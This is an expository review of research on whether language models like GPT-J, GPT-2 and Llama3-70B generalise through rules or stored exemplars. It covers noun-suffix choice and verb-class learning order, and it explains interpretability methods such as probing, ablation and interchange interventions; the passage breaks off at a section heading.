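English has two common endings that turn an adjective into a noun, *-ity* and *-ness*. Adjectives in *-able* nearly always take *-ity* (*availability*), and those in *-ish* take *-ness* (*selfishness*). Adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either (*creativity*, *aggressiveness*). In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) used this variation to compare a rule model and an exemplar model with GPT-J, a language model from 2021 with six billion weights. They chose GPT-J because its training text, the Pile, is public, which let them fit both models to words from the same text and check that their invented adjectives never occurred in it.

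The rule model, the Minimal Generalization Learner, turns what pairs of words have in common into narrow rules, then merges these into broader ones. It scores each rule by how often the rule is correct for the words it covers, and can adjust this score for the number of words that support the rule. For a new adjective, the model applies the matching rule with the highest score.

Their exemplar model, the Generalized Context Model, has no rules. It compares the new adjective *x* with every stored adjective and adds up the similarities separately for each ending *e*:

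S(e) = Σ nᵢ · s(x, wᵢ).

The sum runs over the stored adjectives wᵢ that take the ending *e*, and s(x, wᵢ) is the similarity between *x* and wᵢ. The model predicts the ending with the larger total. The weight nᵢ is 1 for every word in the *type-based* version of the model, and the number of times the word occurs in the training text in the *token-based* version. The rule model also has both versions.

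The models predict different nouns for the invented adjective *pepulative*. In both versions of the rule model, the best matching rule is that adjectives in *-tive* take *-ity*, so both predict *pepulativity*. For adjectives in *-lative*, the Pile contains 88 nouns in *-ity* and 27 in *-ness*, and the type-based exemplar model also predicts *pepulativity*. But several of the adjectives most similar to *pepulative* have very common nouns in *-ness*. For example, *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times and *manipulativity* only 26 times. *Manipulative* therefore favours *-ness* in a token-based model, which counts every occurrence, but neither ending in a type-based model, which counts each noun once. The token-based exemplar model predicts *pepulativeness*, and so does GPT-J.

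Hofmann and colleagues made up 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, such as *tegornable*, *friquish*, *cormasive* and *momogorous*. For each adjective, they compared the probabilities that GPT-J assigned to the two possible nouns with 12 prompts, which gives 600 choices per ending. The table shows how many different nouns of each kind the Pile contains, and how often each model made the same choice as GPT-J.

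| Adjective ending | Nouns in *-ity* | Nouns in *-ness* | Rule model, types | Rule model, tokens | Exemplar model, types | Exemplar model, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 11,081 | 1,034 | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 0 | 1,502 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 4,508 | 2,438 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| *-ous* | 1,372 | 2,450 | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

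The top two rows had to be ties because all four versions always predict *-ity* after *-able* and *-ness* after *-ish*, so they match GPT-J equally often. On the variable endings, the rule and exemplar models gave the same answer for only 54 per cent of the adjectives, so the comparison could favour one of them.

### How far the comparison goes

The token-based exemplar model matched GPT-J best on both variable endings. On *-ous* it led the better rule model by 4.6 percentage points, which is statistically significant but only about 28 of the 600 choices. On *-ive* it led the token-based rule model by 2.6 points, or about 16 choices, a difference Hofmann and colleagues do not mark as significant. The exemplar model therefore clearly beats every version of the rule model on only one of the four endings.

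Storing examples was not enough by itself to match GPT-J. The type-based exemplar model did worse than both versions of the rule model on both variable endings. If Hofmann and colleagues had tested only type-based models, the rule model would have been the better match. The result depends on combining similarity with word frequency.

Even the best model differs from GPT-J on about 30 per cent of choices for the variable endings. Some of this difference may come from the prompts, because each simple model gives one answer per adjective, while GPT-J's answer can change with the wording of the request. If GPT-J chooses *-ness* with eight prompts and *-ity* with four, no fixed answer can match it more than two-thirds of the time. Without knowing how often GPT-J's answers varied in this way, it is hard to say how much of its behaviour the exemplar model leaves unexplained.

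Hofmann and colleagues conclude from their results that rules cannot generate all of these nouns. But they tested only one rule learner, in two versions. Another could include a narrower rule that adjectives in *-ulative* take *-ness*, or choose among competing rules in proportion to their scores instead of always applying the best one. Either change might close a gap of 28 choices in 600. There are also alternatives to the exemplar model that do not use rules. A network like Rumelhart and McClelland's, for example, responds to similarity and frequency without keeping a separate record of each word. The comparison supports the claim that GPT-J behaves more like this exemplar model than like this rule model, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-J compares new words with stored ones.

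### Common words and rare words

GPT-J might still use rules for the regular endings and memory for the others. Pinker and Prince proposed this kind of division for people, and the ties between rule and exemplar models on *-able* and *-ish* are compatible with it. Hofmann and colleagues therefore looked for a case where the two models make different predictions even though the pattern is regular.

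They used adjectives with ten different endings, and selected those for which the Pile contains a noun in *-ity* or in *-ness* but not both. GPT-J's confidence in the noun it had met is the difference

log P(noun in the Pile) − log P(noun not in the Pile).

One test compares two nouns that GPT-J could form from an adjective, such as *selfishness* and *selfishity* from *selfish*. If GPT-J forms such nouns by rule alone, its confidence should not depend on how often each noun occurred in training. If it relies on remembered words, it should be more confident about common nouns than rare ones.

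GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred over 100 times than about those that occurred ten times or fewer. This held for all 12 prompts and all ten endings, including those such as *-less* and *-ish* that almost always take *-ness*. The effect was larger for endings where *-ity* and *-ness* compete. Hofmann and colleagues measured this competition by entropy, the measure of uncertainty used for the carry in the addition example. From the counts in the table, the entropy is 0 bits for *-ish*, about 0.42 for *-able* and about 0.93 for *-ive*. Differences in entropy accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the size of the effect.

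An exemplar model would predict this pattern, because similar words bias it towards the wrong ending for a rare noun but have less effect on a well-learned one. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J does not use a rule for any of the ten endings.

There is good evidence that GPT-J retains information about individual nouns, including regular ones. In a test on 48,995 adjectives from the Pile, it preferred the noun that was more common there in 89.5 per cent of cases. The figure was 84.2 per cent even for adjectives in *-ive*, whose ending is a poor guide to the form of the noun. But a system can remember particular words and also have a general way of forming new ones. Training raises the probability of a noun each time the noun occurs, whatever method the network uses for words it wasn't trained on. The frequency effect therefore counts against the theory that regular nouns leave no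 trace in memory, but it doesn't exclude a mixture of memory and rules.

A strict rule predicts no frequency effect, but an approximate rule might allow some. GPT-J chose *turgeishity* and *prienishity* with one of the prompts, although no noun in *-ishity* occurs in the Pile. Hofmann and colleagues attribute these errors to the influence of earlier parts of the word, and note that a Transformer cannot completely ignore any part of its input. If so, a Transformer that had learned something close to a rule would still show small effects of individual words.

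### From one model to language models in general

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native speakers of English which noun they preferred for each invented adjective. The type-based exemplar model matched the majority's choice most often, in 76 per cent of cases for *-ive* and 64 per cent for *-ous*. GPT-J matched it in 63.2 and 50.3 per cent of cases, and GPT-4 in 44 and 40 per cent. Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, whereas the language models give extra weight to words that occur often.

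A comparison of familiarity supports the same conclusion. People tend to find a rare word familiar if they recognise its parts, as in *precancellation*. On average, GPT-J gave rare words with recognisable parts slightly lower probabilities than other rare words. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the words' slightly lower average frequency, which suggests that recognisable parts gave them no advantage. On this measure, GPT-J lacks an abstraction that people have, because it does not use the many occurrences of *cancel* and *cancellation* as evidence about one reusable part.

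Hofmann and colleagues could not run all of their tests on GPT-4, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. Instead, they prompted GPT-4 to choose a noun. Hu and Levy found that this method can give different results from comparing probabilities. The token-based models matched GPT-4 better than the type-based ones did, but the evidence from confidence and word frequency comes only from GPT-J, and both GPT-J and GPT-4 are now old.

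Later summaries have overstated the result. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, writes that a "compelling body of evidence" suggests language models generalise primarily by analogy to stored examples. His only source for this claim about language models is the paper by Hofmann and colleagues. His example is the invented adjective *friquish*, which GPT-J turns into *friquishness*, supposedly because it resembles words such as *selfish*. But *friquish* belongs to the regular *-ish* class, where the rule model predicts the same noun and matches GPT-J exactly as often as the exemplar model does.

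Kendiukhov suggests that the fundamental computation of a Transformer is analogical pattern matching, and that language models may need far more text than children do because they store individual occurrences of words without forming more abstract entries for them. Both hypotheses are about language models in general, and two noun endings in GPT-J are little evidence for claims that broad. Hofmann and colleagues partly encouraged this generalisation, since their title also refers to large language models generally. A safer summary is that when GPT-J forms nouns from invented adjectives in *-ous*, an exemplar model that counts word frequency predicts its choices better than one particular rule learner does.

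### Whether classes or individual verbs come first

Rule and exemplar accounts can also differ about what a learner acquires first. Researchers who study child language have debated whether children start with general categories or individual words. On an *abstraction-first* account, a child first learns that verbs such as *give* and *sell* behave alike, and later learns how each one differs. On an *exemplar-first* account, the child first stores what it hears with each verb, and gradually forms the class from these stored cases.

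Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested these accounts on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with a 2019 design. They followed its behaviour over 400,000 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once, using copies saved at 450 points. Their largest comparison was between 35 verbs of giving, such as *give* and *sell*, and 36 verbs of motion, such as *go* and *walk*. They collected real sentences with these verbs and cut them off after "to the". The next word should then be a recipient, such as "public" or "family", after a verb of giving, and a place, such as "airport" or "scene", after a verb of motion.

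For each verb, Jian and Manning averaged the model's predictions for the next word over all the sentences with that verb. They then measured how far apart two verbs were by the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between their average predictions P and Q:

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)],

where H is entropy. The divergence is 0 if the model makes identical predictions after both verbs. If the predictions have no words in common, it is about 0.69, using natural logarithms.

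They used these distances to follow two kinds of learning:

- *Class learning* is the share of verbs that are significantly further from verbs in the other class than from verbs in their own. The test ranks the distances and checks whether those to the other class tend to be larger.
- *Item learning* is the average distance between verbs in the same class, which grows as the model picks up what is peculiar to each verb.

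For giving and motion, the verb classes began to separate about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. In a smaller comparison between verbs such as *meet* and verbs such as *spray*, both changes began at the same time. In tests on verbs that need an object and on relative clauses, behaviour common to a class also appeared as soon as any behaviour specific to individual items. Jian and Manning conclude that GPT-2 is biased towards forming abstractions.

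Jian and Manning also considered whether the training text alone could explain this order. They built a simple baseline learner that counts which words occur near each verb in the text used to train GPT-2. In this learner, verbs of giving first moved apart because of chance differences in the early data, then came back together as more data accumulated. The classes separated only after that. They treat the counting learner as an example of exemplar-first learning, and its contrast with GPT-2 as evidence that GPT-2 learns differently.

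Jian and Manning's conclusion and that of Hofmann and colleagues could both be right, although they seem to conflict, because the two studies concern different behaviour at different times. Hofmann and colleagues examined how GPT-J chose between noun endings once it was fully trained, whereas Jian and Manning examined the order in which GPT-2 learned about verbs in the first few hundred steps of training. A model could begin with broad classes and later store so much about individual words that its choices resemble those of an exemplar model. Jian and Manning suggest *-ness* as a case for future work.

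### Learners that only memorise

The argument from learning order works only if a learner without abstractions would show a different order. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, argue that such a learner could show the same order. They simulated learners that keep a separate record for every verb, so nothing they learn about *give* affects their predictions about *sell*. They call these learners pure exemplar models, although the learners are simpler than Hofmann and colleagues' exemplar model, which generalises by similarity.

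The simulated language has 1,000 words and 71 verbs, divided into two classes of 35 and 36. After each verb, 50 words are more likely than the rest. All the verbs share some of these 50 words, verbs in the same class share others, and the rest are specific to one or two verbs. The data therefore contain the classes whether or not a learner represents them.

One learner moves smoothly from complete ignorance to the true pattern of each verb. Its estimate is

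P̂ = (1 − α) · U + α · P,

where U gives all 1,000 words the same probability, P is the verb's true distribution, and α rises from 0 to 1 as learning proceeds. Houghton and Kapatsinski ran it 5,400 times, covering 108 versions of the simulated language with 50 runs each. The classes separated before the individual verbs in 85 per cent of runs, and the individual verbs separated first in 12 per cent. In the other 3 per cent, the researchers did not detect both changes.

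#### A relative and an absolute criterion

This learner has no knowledge of classes, so the order must come from something else. Houghton and Kapatsinski trace it to the criteria for deciding when each kind of learning has begun:

- Class learning begins when at least 10 per cent of verbs are significantly further from the other class than from their own.
- Item learning begins when the average distance within a class exceeds 0.01 and stays there for three measurements in a row.

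The class criterion depends on which distances are larger, however small they all are, whereas the item criterion requires the distances to reach a fixed size.

Early in learning, the learner's predictions are nearly the same for every verb, so all the distances are tiny. While α is small, each distance grows roughly in proportion to α². Suppose that at α = 0.1 the distance is 0.0008 between two verbs of the same class and 0.0016 between verbs of different classes. The class criterion can then be met, because the distance between classes is twice the distance within a class. But the distance within a class still has to grow more than twelvefold to reach 0.01, which happens at an α of about 0.35. The learner is learning both the classes and the individual verbs from the start, at the same rate, but until then an observer who applies both criteria would report that it knows only the classes.

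It is like timing one runner until she overtakes a rival and another until he has covered a kilometre. Which happens first depends on the choice of events as well as on the runners.

#### How strongly a learner reacts to each word

The relative criterion does not always come first, because real learners meet words one at a time and early examples can be misleading. Houghton and Kapatsinski's other learner estimates the probability of a word after a verb as

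P̂ = (count + k) / (N + kV),

where *count* is how often the word has followed the verb, N is the number of words observed after that verb, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The number k acts as if the learner had already met every word k times before training began. It is a standard way to stop a learner from giving zero probability to words it has not yet met, and Jian and Manning's baseline uses it too.

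If V = 1,000, N = 10 and a word has occurred 3 times, its estimated probability with k = 0.001 is 3.001/11, or about 0.27. With k = 0.5, it is 3.5/510, or about 0.007. From the same data, the learner with the smaller k produces an estimate close to the word's 30 per cent share of the sample, while the other learner's estimate rises only from its starting value of 0.001 to about 0.007.

When k is small, two verbs of the same class look very different after a few observations because different words happened to follow them. Their distance passes 0.01 almost immediately, so item learning seems to come first. When k is large, chance differences have little effect, and the class pattern can pass the relative test while all the distances are still small. The table gives the share of runs with each order.

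| k | Classes first | Individual verbs first | At the same measurement | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 17.0% | 9.9% | 2.8% |

Every row describes a learner that only memorises. Changing k reverses the usual order without adding any abstraction. The order also reversed when some verbs were much more frequent than others, but only with a larger k.

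This makes Jian and Manning's baseline less informative. Their counting learner differs from GPT-2 in having no shared representation of verbs, but it may also differ in how much each observation changes its predictions. A single baseline with k = 0.5 cannot show which difference matters. Setting k = 0.5 also has a different effect in the two studies, because the effect of k depends on V and N. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, about 50 times as many as the simulated language, and the baseline counted words in tens of millions of examples.

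### What remains of the argument from order

Houghton and Kapatsinski offer a counterexample to an inference, and a few clear cases would have been enough for that. They do not claim that GPT-2 is a memoriser. The 85 per cent figure is the share of runs under the settings they chose, not an estimate of how often memorisers in general behave this way. When the 50 likely words varied most in strength and very few of them were shared only within a class, the classes came first in only 3 per cent of runs.

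Houghton and Kapatsinski's simulation does not reproduce Jian and Manning's procedure exactly. Jian and Manning judged the start of learning for the verb classes from plotted curves, without a fixed threshold. Houghton and Kapatsinski took 0.01 from the later experiment on sentence structure, where it meant a rise above each verb's own starting level, and chose the 10 per cent threshold themselves. They varied both thresholds widely for two representative learners, and the order never changed. Judging a rise by eye probably still amounts to using an absolute criterion, because a curve has to move a visible distance before anyone notices. But nobody has shown that such a criterion accounts for the 50 steps in GPT-2. Houghton and Kapatsinski say they could not check because the saved copies of the model are not public, although Jian and Manning write that a team including Manning released them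 in 2021.

The simulated learners also lack a mechanism that could make GPT-2 react cautiously to single observations. For this mechanism, Houghton and Kapatsinski cite separate work by Kapatsinski, according to which Transformers balance what they have observed about a word against averages for its class. This would suppress chance differences, as a large k does, but it requires information to pass between words, which the simulated learners do not allow. Houghton and Kapatsinski argue that such pooling can result from the way a network distributes information over shared weights, without any separate representation of the class. Jian and Manning could reasonably answer that a model which uses class averages to predict individual verbs has learned something general about the class.

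Jian and Manning have other evidence, but a memoriser might produce some of it too. They tracked the probability of single nouns over training. The probability of "airport", for example, rose and fell in much the same way after different verbs of motion, while its course after verbs of giving diverged earlier. In Houghton and Kapatsinski's smooth learner, a word's probability rises steadily after every verb that favours it and falls steadily after every other verb. Verbs of the same class would therefore show matching curves for the words they share, even though the learner never compares the verbs.

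A more informative test would use verbs that are rare in the training text. With k = 0.5 and V = 1,000, a memoriser trained on ten examples of a verb still gives about 98 per cent of the weight to its starting assumption that all words are equally likely, and it cannot use examples of more common verbs. If GPT-2 predicted recipients as confidently after a rare verb of giving as after *give*, and the verb had too few examples to explain that confidence, the result would rule out the memorisers in the simulation. An exemplar model that compares verbs by similarity could still produce this result, because it would treat the rare verb like its closest neighbours. To distinguish that model from one that represents the class, researchers would need a case where the two predict differently, such as a rare verb of giving whose closest neighbours are verbs of motion.

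## Looking inside the model for an abstraction

When two mechanisms predict the same behaviour, researchers who have a network's weights can still compare the mechanisms by examining the network's internal states. They can read information out of a state, remove part of the network, or swap a state between two inputs. Of these methods, reading supports the weakest conclusions and swapping supports the strongest.

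### Reading information out of a state

A researcher can look for a carry in a network that adds by recording the network's states for many sums. They then train a probe to tell from a state whether the sum has a carry, and test it on new sums. If the probe succeeds, the states contain information about the carry. But a powerful enough probe could find the digits 7 and 8 in a state and add them itself, even if the network had not worked out the carry. Researchers therefore usually restrict probes to very simple calculations, such as a weighted sum of the numbers that make up the state.

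A probe can also succeed by reading a property other than the one its designer intended. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, show how to check for this. They trained small Transformers to continue patterns of arbitrary symbols. With words in place of the symbols, a prompt might contain the example *lamp river lamp* (pattern ABA), followed by the unfinished example *stone cloud*. The right continuation is *stone*. If the first example were *lamp river river* (pattern ABB), the right continuation would be *cloud*.

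Li and Webb trained probes at different layers on ABA prompts to predict whether a particular word in the unfinished example was the right answer. The right answer in these prompts is always the example's first word, so a probe could predict correctly from either the word's role in the pattern or the answer itself. In ABB prompts the first word is wrong, so the two methods give opposite predictions. When tested on ABB prompts, the probes for the first five layers always predicted from the role, while those from the eighth layer onwards always predicted from the answer.

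These results show what information the states contain at each depth, but the network may not use it, just as the addition table does not use the information about carrying that its entries contain.

### Removing a part

*Ablation* tests whether a network needs a part. The researcher switches the part off, often by setting its output to zero or to an average value, and measures how much performance drops. For example, forcing the carry to 0 in the column-addition device causes errors only in sums that need a carry, which links the part to carrying.

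Ablation, or removing part of a network, is less informative when it damages performance generally. Cutting a calculator's power would spoil every sum, but the power supply doesn't represent anything about addition. Researchers therefore also remove similar parts they expect to be irrelevant and compare the damage. Ablation can also miss a mechanism that the network uses. If the network normally uses two copies of it, removing either one may change nothing. Removing a part can also put the rest of the network into a condition that never occurs in normal use, and this may cause some of the damage.

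### Swapping states between inputs

In an *interchange intervention*, the experimenter runs the network on a *base* input but replaces one of its states with the value that state has for a *source* input. Suppose the base is 42 + 36, which has no carry, and the source is 47 + 38, which has one. With the source's carry, the column-addition device should answer 88 instead of 78. Because the experimenter predicts a particular wrong answer in advance, this tests what the state represents as well as whether the device depends on it.

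*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the swap produces an answer that neither input would produce on its own. Each input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

| Input | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Answer |
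|---|---|---|---|
| Base: pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | Yes | No | False |
| Source: square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | No | Yes | False |
| Base with the source's result for the second pair | Yes | Yes | True |

If a network uses this algorithm, replacing the state that holds the result for the second pair with the corresponding state from the source should change the network's answer to True. The experimenter can't have copied that answer from the source by mistake, because the source's answer is False.

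To score a whole set of swaps, researchers use the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA):

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(bᵢ, sᵢ) = A(bᵢ, sᵢ)].

Here N(bᵢ, sᵢ) is the network's output for base bᵢ with the chosen state from source sᵢ, and A(bᵢ, sᵢ) is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

The score needs a baseline. If all 10,000 sums from the addition example are equally likely, a random base and source have the same carry in 50.5 per cent of pairs. In those pairs, swapping the carry should not change the answer, so swapping an irrelevant state would still score 50.5 per cent. Only pairs with different carries test whether the state holds the carry.

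An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if the two match exactly under intervention. The researcher first draws up an *alignment*, which states which parts of the network correspond to each variable of the algorithm and how to translate their values. For every intervention that the alignment covers, translating the network's resulting states must then give the same values as intervening on the algorithm directly. In symbols,

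τ(Nᵢ) = A_ω(i),

where Nᵢ is the full set of values in the network after intervention i, τ translates these into the algorithm's variables, and A_ω(i) is the set of values in the algorithm after the corresponding intervention ω(i). In practice the match is seldom perfect, and the IIA measures how close it is.

Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of a small network by hand so that the shape algorithm is a causal abstraction of it. They could check this exhaustively, because three shapes in four places give only 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source. For a network that learns the task by training, the weights do not reveal whether it uses the algorithm. Earlier work by Geiger and others found a match by searching for a rotation, a new set of axes for the network's states, under which the algorithm fitted. (Whether such a search could make a different algorithm fit equally well is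 a separate question.)

A causal abstraction doesn't have to be general. For example, the full addition table has one, an algorithm that selects a row and a column and returns the entry. A perfect match between a network and an algorithm therefore supports the claim that the network works as the algorithm describes, but whether the network has an internal abstraction depends on whether one of the algorithm's variables stands for a shared relation, as the carry does.

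### Behaviour as a model with two variables

If the base and the source are the same input, the swap replaces a state with itself, and the network gives its normal answer. Geiger and colleagues point out that if an experimenter makes only such swaps, the IIA equals the rate at which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If the algorithm is always right, this is the network's ordinary accuracy.

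A behavioural evaluation is therefore the limiting case of a causal test, in which the model of the network has only an input variable and an output variable. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the full table and the column-addition device both fit this model perfectly. Adding the carry as a third variable separates them. On this view, claims about behaviour and mechanism differ in how many intermediate steps they specify, and a claim about behaviour alone is the weakest because it specifies none.

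Geiger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to LIME, a popular method that explains a complicated model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs on similar inputs. Two models with identical behaviour get the same explanation from LIME, however different they are inside. The simpler model may be a decision tree with many steps, but LIME compares only the two models' outputs, so the tree's steps are no evidence of how the complicated model works.

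### Three kinds of attention head in Llama3-70B

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used ablation and swaps to study the ABA and ABB patterns in Llama3-70B, a 70-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2024. Psychologists had used the same patterns to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished third, all built from randomly chosen tokens so that the model could not rely on which words usually go together. The model continued the pattern correctly for 95 per cent of 2,000 prompts.

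A Transformer keeps a separate state for each token and updates these states layer by layer. Within a layer, components called *attention heads* move information from one token's position to another's. A head compares a *query* from the receiving position with a *key* from each possible source, and takes more of the *value* from sources whose keys match the query well. Because the key and value are separate, a head can use one property to choose a position and copy a different property from it.

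Yang and colleagues propose that three types of attention head solve the task in sequence. In one example of the task, the prompt is *lamp river lamp*, *stone cloud stone*, *paper green*, and the answer is *paper*.

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, compare the third word of each example with the two before it. The second *lamp* matches the first, so the head copies information from that position. It copies the position within the example and not the word, which marks the third word as an instance of A. The same happens with *stone*. In *lamp river river*, the match would be with the second word, and the mark would be B.
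2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They take the marks from the third word of each complete example. Both are A, so the heads predict that the next item will be an A, without yet settling on a word.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the word that has the role A in the unfinished example. This is *paper*, and the heads raise its probability.

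The second step resembles what *induction heads* do. Earlier researchers had found these in language models. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. It could not make the prediction here, because *green* has not occurred before.

#### Separating the variable from the word

To test the first two types of head, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts that give the same word different roles. For the example above, the source prompt would be *river lamp lamp*, *cloud stone stone*, *green paper*. It follows ABB, but each complete triplet ends in the same word as before, and the right continuation is still *paper*.

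If a head's output carries the word *lamp* or the answer *paper*, moving that output from the source to the base should change nothing. If the output carries the variable B, the later layers should retrieve the second word of the base's unfinished example, *green*. As in the shape task, this answer is wrong for both prompts, so it is hard to explain unless the swap moved the variable.

To test the retrieval heads, Yang and colleagues kept the rule the same and reversed only the last two words, so the source ends in *green paper* and its answer is *green*. A head that carries the word should change the base's answer to *green*, while one that carries the variable A should leave it as *paper*.

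They measured each effect in *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

s = (patched logit of *green* − patched logit of *paper*) − (original logit of *green* − original logit of *paper*).

If *paper* originally leads by 6 and *green* leads by 2 after the swap, s is 8. If the swap only cuts *paper*'s lead from 6 to 4, s is 2 and the model still answers *paper*. A positive score therefore shows that the preference moved in the predicted direction, but the answer may not have changed.

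The effects appeared where the proposal predicts. Swaps that could move the variable had an effect in early layers at the third word of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Swaps that could move the word had an effect in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. Relatively few heads produced these effects. Each score is an average over only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

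Yang and colleagues then removed the heads in order of their scores, using another 20 prompts. For each of the three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, and had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result. They conclude that the heads are both sufficient and necessary for the task. "Necessary" is a fair description of the ablation result, but the heads are "sufficient" only in the narrow sense that changing their outputs changes the model's preference as predicted while the rest of the network keeps running. The experiment does not show that the heads could do the task alone.

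#### How abstract the variables are

The first two types of head produced mostly similar outputs for different words in the same role, but those outputs still retained some information about the word. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the mechanism as an approximate version of symbol processing, and suggest this could explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

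Yang and colleagues also compared the symbolic induction heads with heads described in other research. Their scores barely correlated with those of ordinary induction heads (0.13), but correlated strongly (0.82) with those of heads that produce *function vectors*, which are states that carry a task from the examples in a prompt to the place where the model has to apply it. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same. If so, the symbolic account is a new description of a known mechanism, at least for this task.

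Llama3-70B has an internal abstraction by the definition used here. One of its states represents the relation "the third item repeats the first". That state is largely the same for *lamp* and *stone*, and moving it changes the model's preference as the relation predicts. The abstraction is about as narrow as the carry. Yang and colleagues conclude much more broadly that reasoning in large language models depends on symbolic mechanisms, but a task about repeated words is limited evidence for that.

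### Training conditions and the later appearance of symbols

Li and Webb studied what leads a network to develop such a mechanism. They trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB, mostly with the design of GPT-2 small. To measure whether a network represented the rule, they averaged its state at the third word across many ABA examples, and separately across many ABB examples. In a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average from the state at that position and added the ABB average, in every layer at once. They did the reverse for ABB prompts. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the answer that the opposite rule requires.

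They took this measurement when a network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. The flip rate was higher when the training data were more varied.

| What varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of symbols | 50 symbols: 0% | 500 symbols: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 symbols | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Symbols that occurred in only one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

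Networks trained on few examples also had low flip rates, but they failed on new prompts, so their lack of a general mechanism is unsurprising. The networks in the table did well on new prompts of the same type. With 50 symbols, about 11 million prompts are possible, and the training data contained 2 million of them, so a network that had only stored those answers could not have reached 95 per cent.

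Li and Webb believe that these networks first solved the task with simple statistics about individual symbols. When training continued long after accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate rose sharply. In a 12-layer network with 50 symbols, this took about 6.5 times as long as reaching high accuracy. Testing only the network's answers on ordinary prompts would have shown success throughout and missed the change of mechanism. In Nanda's modular-addition network, however, the score on unseen sums did reveal the change.

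A smaller network is less likely to have enough capacity for the statistical solution. A network with two layers and about half a million weights took longer to solve the task, but its flip rate was already 96.2 per cent when it did.

A low flip rate shows that changing an average state does not reverse the rule, but it does not identify the method the network uses instead. The flip rate would also be low if the network represented the roles differently for each symbol. Li and Webb have behavioural evidence for the statistical explanation in one case. They trained networks on 100 symbols, each occurring only as A or only as B, then exchanged the roles in the test. The networks failed, as expected if they had learned which symbols belong to which role. A behavioural test can therefore expose this shortcut without access to internal states, provided the tester thinks to exchange the roles.

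These networks share only part of Llama3-70B's mechanism. They developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two types of head, and applied the rule by rotating the state at the end of the prompt. A plain network with no attention heads reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs, though Li and Webb do not know how it implements the rule. An internal abstraction can therefore exist without the components that Yang and colleagues identified.

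### Changing the operation in a word problem

Tasks with ABA and ABB are artificial, but researchers have made similar swaps in problems closer to ordinary use. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, split solving a math word problem into two skills, finding the expression the story calls for, such as 5 + 3, and calculating it. They first tested each skill separately in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Without a chain of thought, the models were better at finding the expression than at calculating it.

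Letting four of the models write out their steps raised accuracy on calculation by an average of 58.7 percentage points. When the problems contained letters instead of numbers and the models only had to give the expression, the average gain was 6.7 points. A wrong final answer is therefore weak evidence that a model misunderstood the problem, since the model may have found the right expression and miscalculated.

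Cheng and colleagues then examined how Llama-3 8B solves simple problems in a single step. They generated 3,600 problems from 1,200 templates and found that information about the operation reached the end of the prompt at around layers 13 and 14. Information about the numbers arrived at layers 15 and 16, and the model did the main calculation at layer 18. To check this order, they took states from a problem that requires 5 + 3 and inserted them, one layer at a time, into a problem that requires 11 − 7.

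| Layer of the swap | What the state should contain | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 | Addition, but not yet 5 and 3 | 11 + 7 = 18 |
| 15–16 | Addition, with 5 and 3 arriving | Moves towards 5 + 3 = 8 |
| 18 | Everything needed for the answer | 8 |

The results followed this pattern. The probability of the answer 18 started to rise with swaps at layer 13, peaked at layer 14, and fell at layer 15, while the probability of 8 kept rising until layer 18. Neither problem has the answer 18, so the swap must have moved the operation without the numbers.

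In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues took the state from a problem that used letters instead of numbers, with the answer x − y, and inserted it into one whose answer is 5 + 3 = 8. When they swapped the state at around layer 15, the model came to prefer 2, the answer to 5 − 3. The model could not have copied the 2 from the source, which had no numbers. Multiplication and division also carried over into addition problems, and the effect was nearly the same when the source and target stories used unrelated templates.

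This is good evidence that Llama-3 8B has a state that represents subtraction across problems with different stories, and with letters as well as numbers. Cheng and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the competing answers but did not report how often the preferred answer changed, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its reliability. The experiments also provide little evidence about how the model calculates once it has the operation and the numbers. It might use something like the two paths that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

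### The geometry of an inferred rule

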